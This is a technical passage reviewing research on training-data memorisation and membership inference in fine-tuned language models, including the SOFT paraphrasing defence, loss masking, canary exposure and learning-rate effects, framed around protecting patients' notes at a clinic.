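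Stronger privacy protection reduces how much the model learns from fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on research papers using LoRA with differential privacy. The base model's perplexity on the papers was 13.19. Training at ε = 1 lowered it only to 12.86, and their ensemble of tests had an AUC of 0.57. At ε = 100, the perplexity was 11.66 and the AUC was 0.74. A guarantee with ε = 100 allows the probability of an outcome to change by a factor of up to $e^{100}$, which is too weak to matter in practice, so any protection at that setting has to be measured by experiment.

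### Paraphrasing the examples that look memorised

Zhang and colleagues designed their own defence, SOFT, to protect only some of the examples and so preserve more of the model's quality. It has four steps:

1. The model makes one pass over the original training data.
2. At the start of each later epoch, the software computes the average loss on a validation set.
3. It replaces every training example whose loss is below that average with a version that another language model has partly paraphrased. By default, the first half stays as written and the second half changes.
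4. The model trains on the mixture of original and altered examples.

Training on an altered note $\tilde x$ instead of the original $x$ replaces the original's own term $\lVert g_x\rVert^2$ with $\langle g_x, g_{\tilde x}\rangle$. This should reduce the leak considerably, since Shilov and colleagues found that a paraphrase had 0.13 to 0.34 times the effect of an exact copy.

On Llama-3.2-3B, ten membership tests had an average AUC of 0.77 to 0.86 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.52 to 0.61 after fine-tuning with SOFT, depending on the kind of text. The 0.61 average was for GitHub code, where the same tests already averaged 0.63 on the base model. On research papers, ordinary fine-tuning lowered perplexity from 12.26 to 9.78, while SOFT lowered it to 10.49, keeping about 70% of the improvement.

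SOFT offers little to a developer who trains for one epoch, because the first pass uses every example in its original form. Zhang and colleagues found a leak in Pythia after one epoch, so it is also odd that so little of SOFT's first pass was detectable at the end. Later training may have weakened the trace. The first pass may also have affected the model less than it sounds, since SOFT's pseudocode shows it as one update on the average loss of the whole dataset. With 1,000 examples, each example's contribution to that update would be divided by 1,000.

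The selection rule also has the calibration problem, so SOFT will often paraphrase notes that are full of stock phrases and were never at risk. The loss on a patient's unusual note might fall from 4.0 to 3.0 and still be above the validation average. SOFT would leave that note unchanged, although it may be one of the most exposed.

A paraphrase has to keep most of the meaning to be useful for training, so it may still name the patient's disease and drugs. By default, SOFT also leaves half of the original wording in place. Zhang and colleagues tested three attackers who knew something about the defence, using the research papers and the ensemble of tests:

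| Setting | AUC | Members identified at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.807 | 25.8% |
| SOFT, ordinary attack | 0.568 | 3.3% |
| SOFT, attacker paraphrases the texts | 0.575 | 13.6% |
| SOFT, attacker also knows the selection rule | 0.595 | 14.9% |
| SOFT, attacker scores only unparaphrased text | 0.651 | 8.6% |

They conclude that adaptive attacks leave SOFT's performance unaffected. The AUCs of the two paraphrasing attackers support that, but the last column doesn't. There, an attacker who could imitate the paraphrasing identified more than four times as many members as the ordinary attack did, and more than half as many as with no defence.

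A clinic would also have to decide where to run the paraphrasing model. The main experiments used commercial models such as GPT-4, but using one would mean sending patients' notes to another company. Zhang and colleagues also tried BART, an older open model that the clinic could run itself, and describe the protection as comparable. With BART, the loss test on research papers had an AUC of 0.57, compared with 0.53 for the commercial paraphrasers. But the test identified 13.7% of members at a false positive rate of 1%, up from 0.6%.

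### Sensitive text in the prompt

So far, the model has learned to predict every token of a note. Developers who train a model to answer requests often use *loss masking*, which counts only the response $y$ and not the prompt $x$:

$$L(\theta;x,y) = -\sum_{t}\log p(y_t\mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1};\theta)$$

When the loss is computed only on the response, the prompt's tokens still influence the update because the model uses them to predict the response. If the response repeats a record number from the prompt, the model can learn to copy it. Once it copies well, its error on the number is close to zero, so the update stores almost nothing about it. If the number appears only in the response, the model has to memorise it to lower the loss.

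In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) tested this at OpenAI. They fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B for one epoch on about 10,000 customer queries to a bank, including 64 canaries that each paired an invented customer with a random four-digit code. The response always contained the code, while the prompt contained either the code or "[redacted]", depending on the run. Afterwards, they hid the code from the prompt and ranked it against all 10,000 possible codes.

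When the code was visible in the prompt during training, the median exposure was still below 1.2 after 64 appearances, close to the median of about 1 that guessing would give. When the prompt hid the code, the median reached the maximum of 13.29 by 16 appearances, so at least half of the codes ranked first. The models trained on visible codes had learned to copy from the prompt. When given a different code there, they reproduced the new one every time.

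A vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, behaved the same way when the code was in a screenshot. After 128 appearances of a visible code, the median exposure was only 1.39. Hidden codes reached a median of 4.11 after a single appearance, which puts a typical code in the top 6% of 20,000 candidates. The median for hidden codes that appeared once rose to 6.99 when the training data also contained other canaries that appeared 8 or 16 times each. An auditor who plants canaries at several frequencies in one run may therefore overestimate the exposure of the rare ones.

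These results imply that partial redaction can be riskier than none. Suppose the clinic trains a model to turn rough notes into finished ones. If it removes record numbers from the rough notes but leaves them in the finished ones, it creates the condition in which the model memorised most. Leaving the numbers in both would be safer, and removing them from both would be safer still.

The other case is sensitive text that appears in the prompt but never in the response. Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues studied this case in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026), using 26,306 German hospital discharge summaries. They trained models to write a follow-up plan from the rest of the summary, so patients' names appeared only in the input. They then gave each model the 50 tokens before a name and checked whether it produced the name.

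Llama-3.2-1B produced one correct name before fine-tuning and one after. When the attacker also supplied the first letter, correct completions rose from 25 to 91, but they covered 15 different names both before and after. Other training runs showed a smaller increase, to an average of 46 correct completions. Some larger models gave fewer correct completions after fine-tuning. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, fell from 83 to 48.

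Szep and colleagues describe this as a persistent risk and found that fine-tuning made the models more confident about the names. That confidence could come from learning what hospital documents look like. The comparison can't rule this out because it doesn't include names from summaries held out of training. The evidence that the models memorised input-only names is therefore fairly weak, which is expected when the loss is masked. It also comes from runs of 10 to 25 epochs, so a single epoch should lead to even less memorisation.

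In their tests of defences, differential privacy at ε = 6 reduced the average number of correct completions on the 1-billion-parameter model from 46 to 27, while the score for the follow-up plans fell from 0.719 to 0.701. On the 8-billion-parameter model it made little difference, with 50 correct completions compared with 48. The base model could already complete 83, and differential privacy can't remove what a model can guess without the training data. Further training to prefer text with the names masked did work on the 8-billion-parameter model, leaving only three correct completions, but it lowered the score from 0.739 to 0.701.

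Both studies measured whether a model could recall a secret, not whether an observer could tell that a record was in the training set. Under loss masking, the response still contributes to the training loss, so an observer who has both the prompt and the response could compute the loss on the response and run an ordinary membership test.

### Learning rate, stopping point and access

The learning rate is the most direct control, since the own term is proportional to it. Schwarzschild and colleagues placed hidden-code canaries in the first, middle or last fifth of the epoch, with each canary appearing eight times. At a constant learning rate, the median exposure was 3.68 for the first fifth, 8.74 for the middle and 13.29 for the last. When the rate declined towards zero, the corresponding medians were 8.76, 8.16 and 1.32. A clinic could therefore put its most sensitive notes at the end of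 a declining schedule, but the model would then learn very little from them.

Szep and colleagues also found that their model memorised personal details in document headers only at a learning rate about ten times higher. Lower rates also reduce useful learning, so the result from Ustaomeroglu and colleagues is more persuasive. They found less memorisation at lower rates even when they compared models with the same training loss. Larger batches should have a similar effect if the learning rate stays the same. Amit, Goldsteen and Farkash (2024) found in *SoK: Reducing the Vulnerability of Fine-tuned Language Models to Membership Inference Attacks* that larger batches gave good protection, but their models were text classifiers, which output a label rather than text.

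Exposure rose with further epochs in most of the experiments described earlier, which is good evidence for stopping early. But a model stopped after one epoch has still seen every example once, and at that point Ilić and colleagues could already identify over half of the members of GPT-2-XL's training set. A clinic that needs to protect every patient could hardly accept that much exposure.

Withholding token probabilities should also make membership tests harder. Ilić and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues, and Marek and colleagues all gave the attacker these probabilities. Marek and colleagues say they couldn't run their attacks on closed models such as GPT-4 partly because those models don't return enough detail. None of the three groups attacked the same fine-tuned model with and without probabilities, so the benefit of withholding them hasn't been measured. Withholding them doesn't remove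 the trace in the weights, and it wouldn't have stopped Szep and colleagues' extraction attack, which needs only generated text. A clinic that publishes its fine-tuned weights can't withhold the probabilities.
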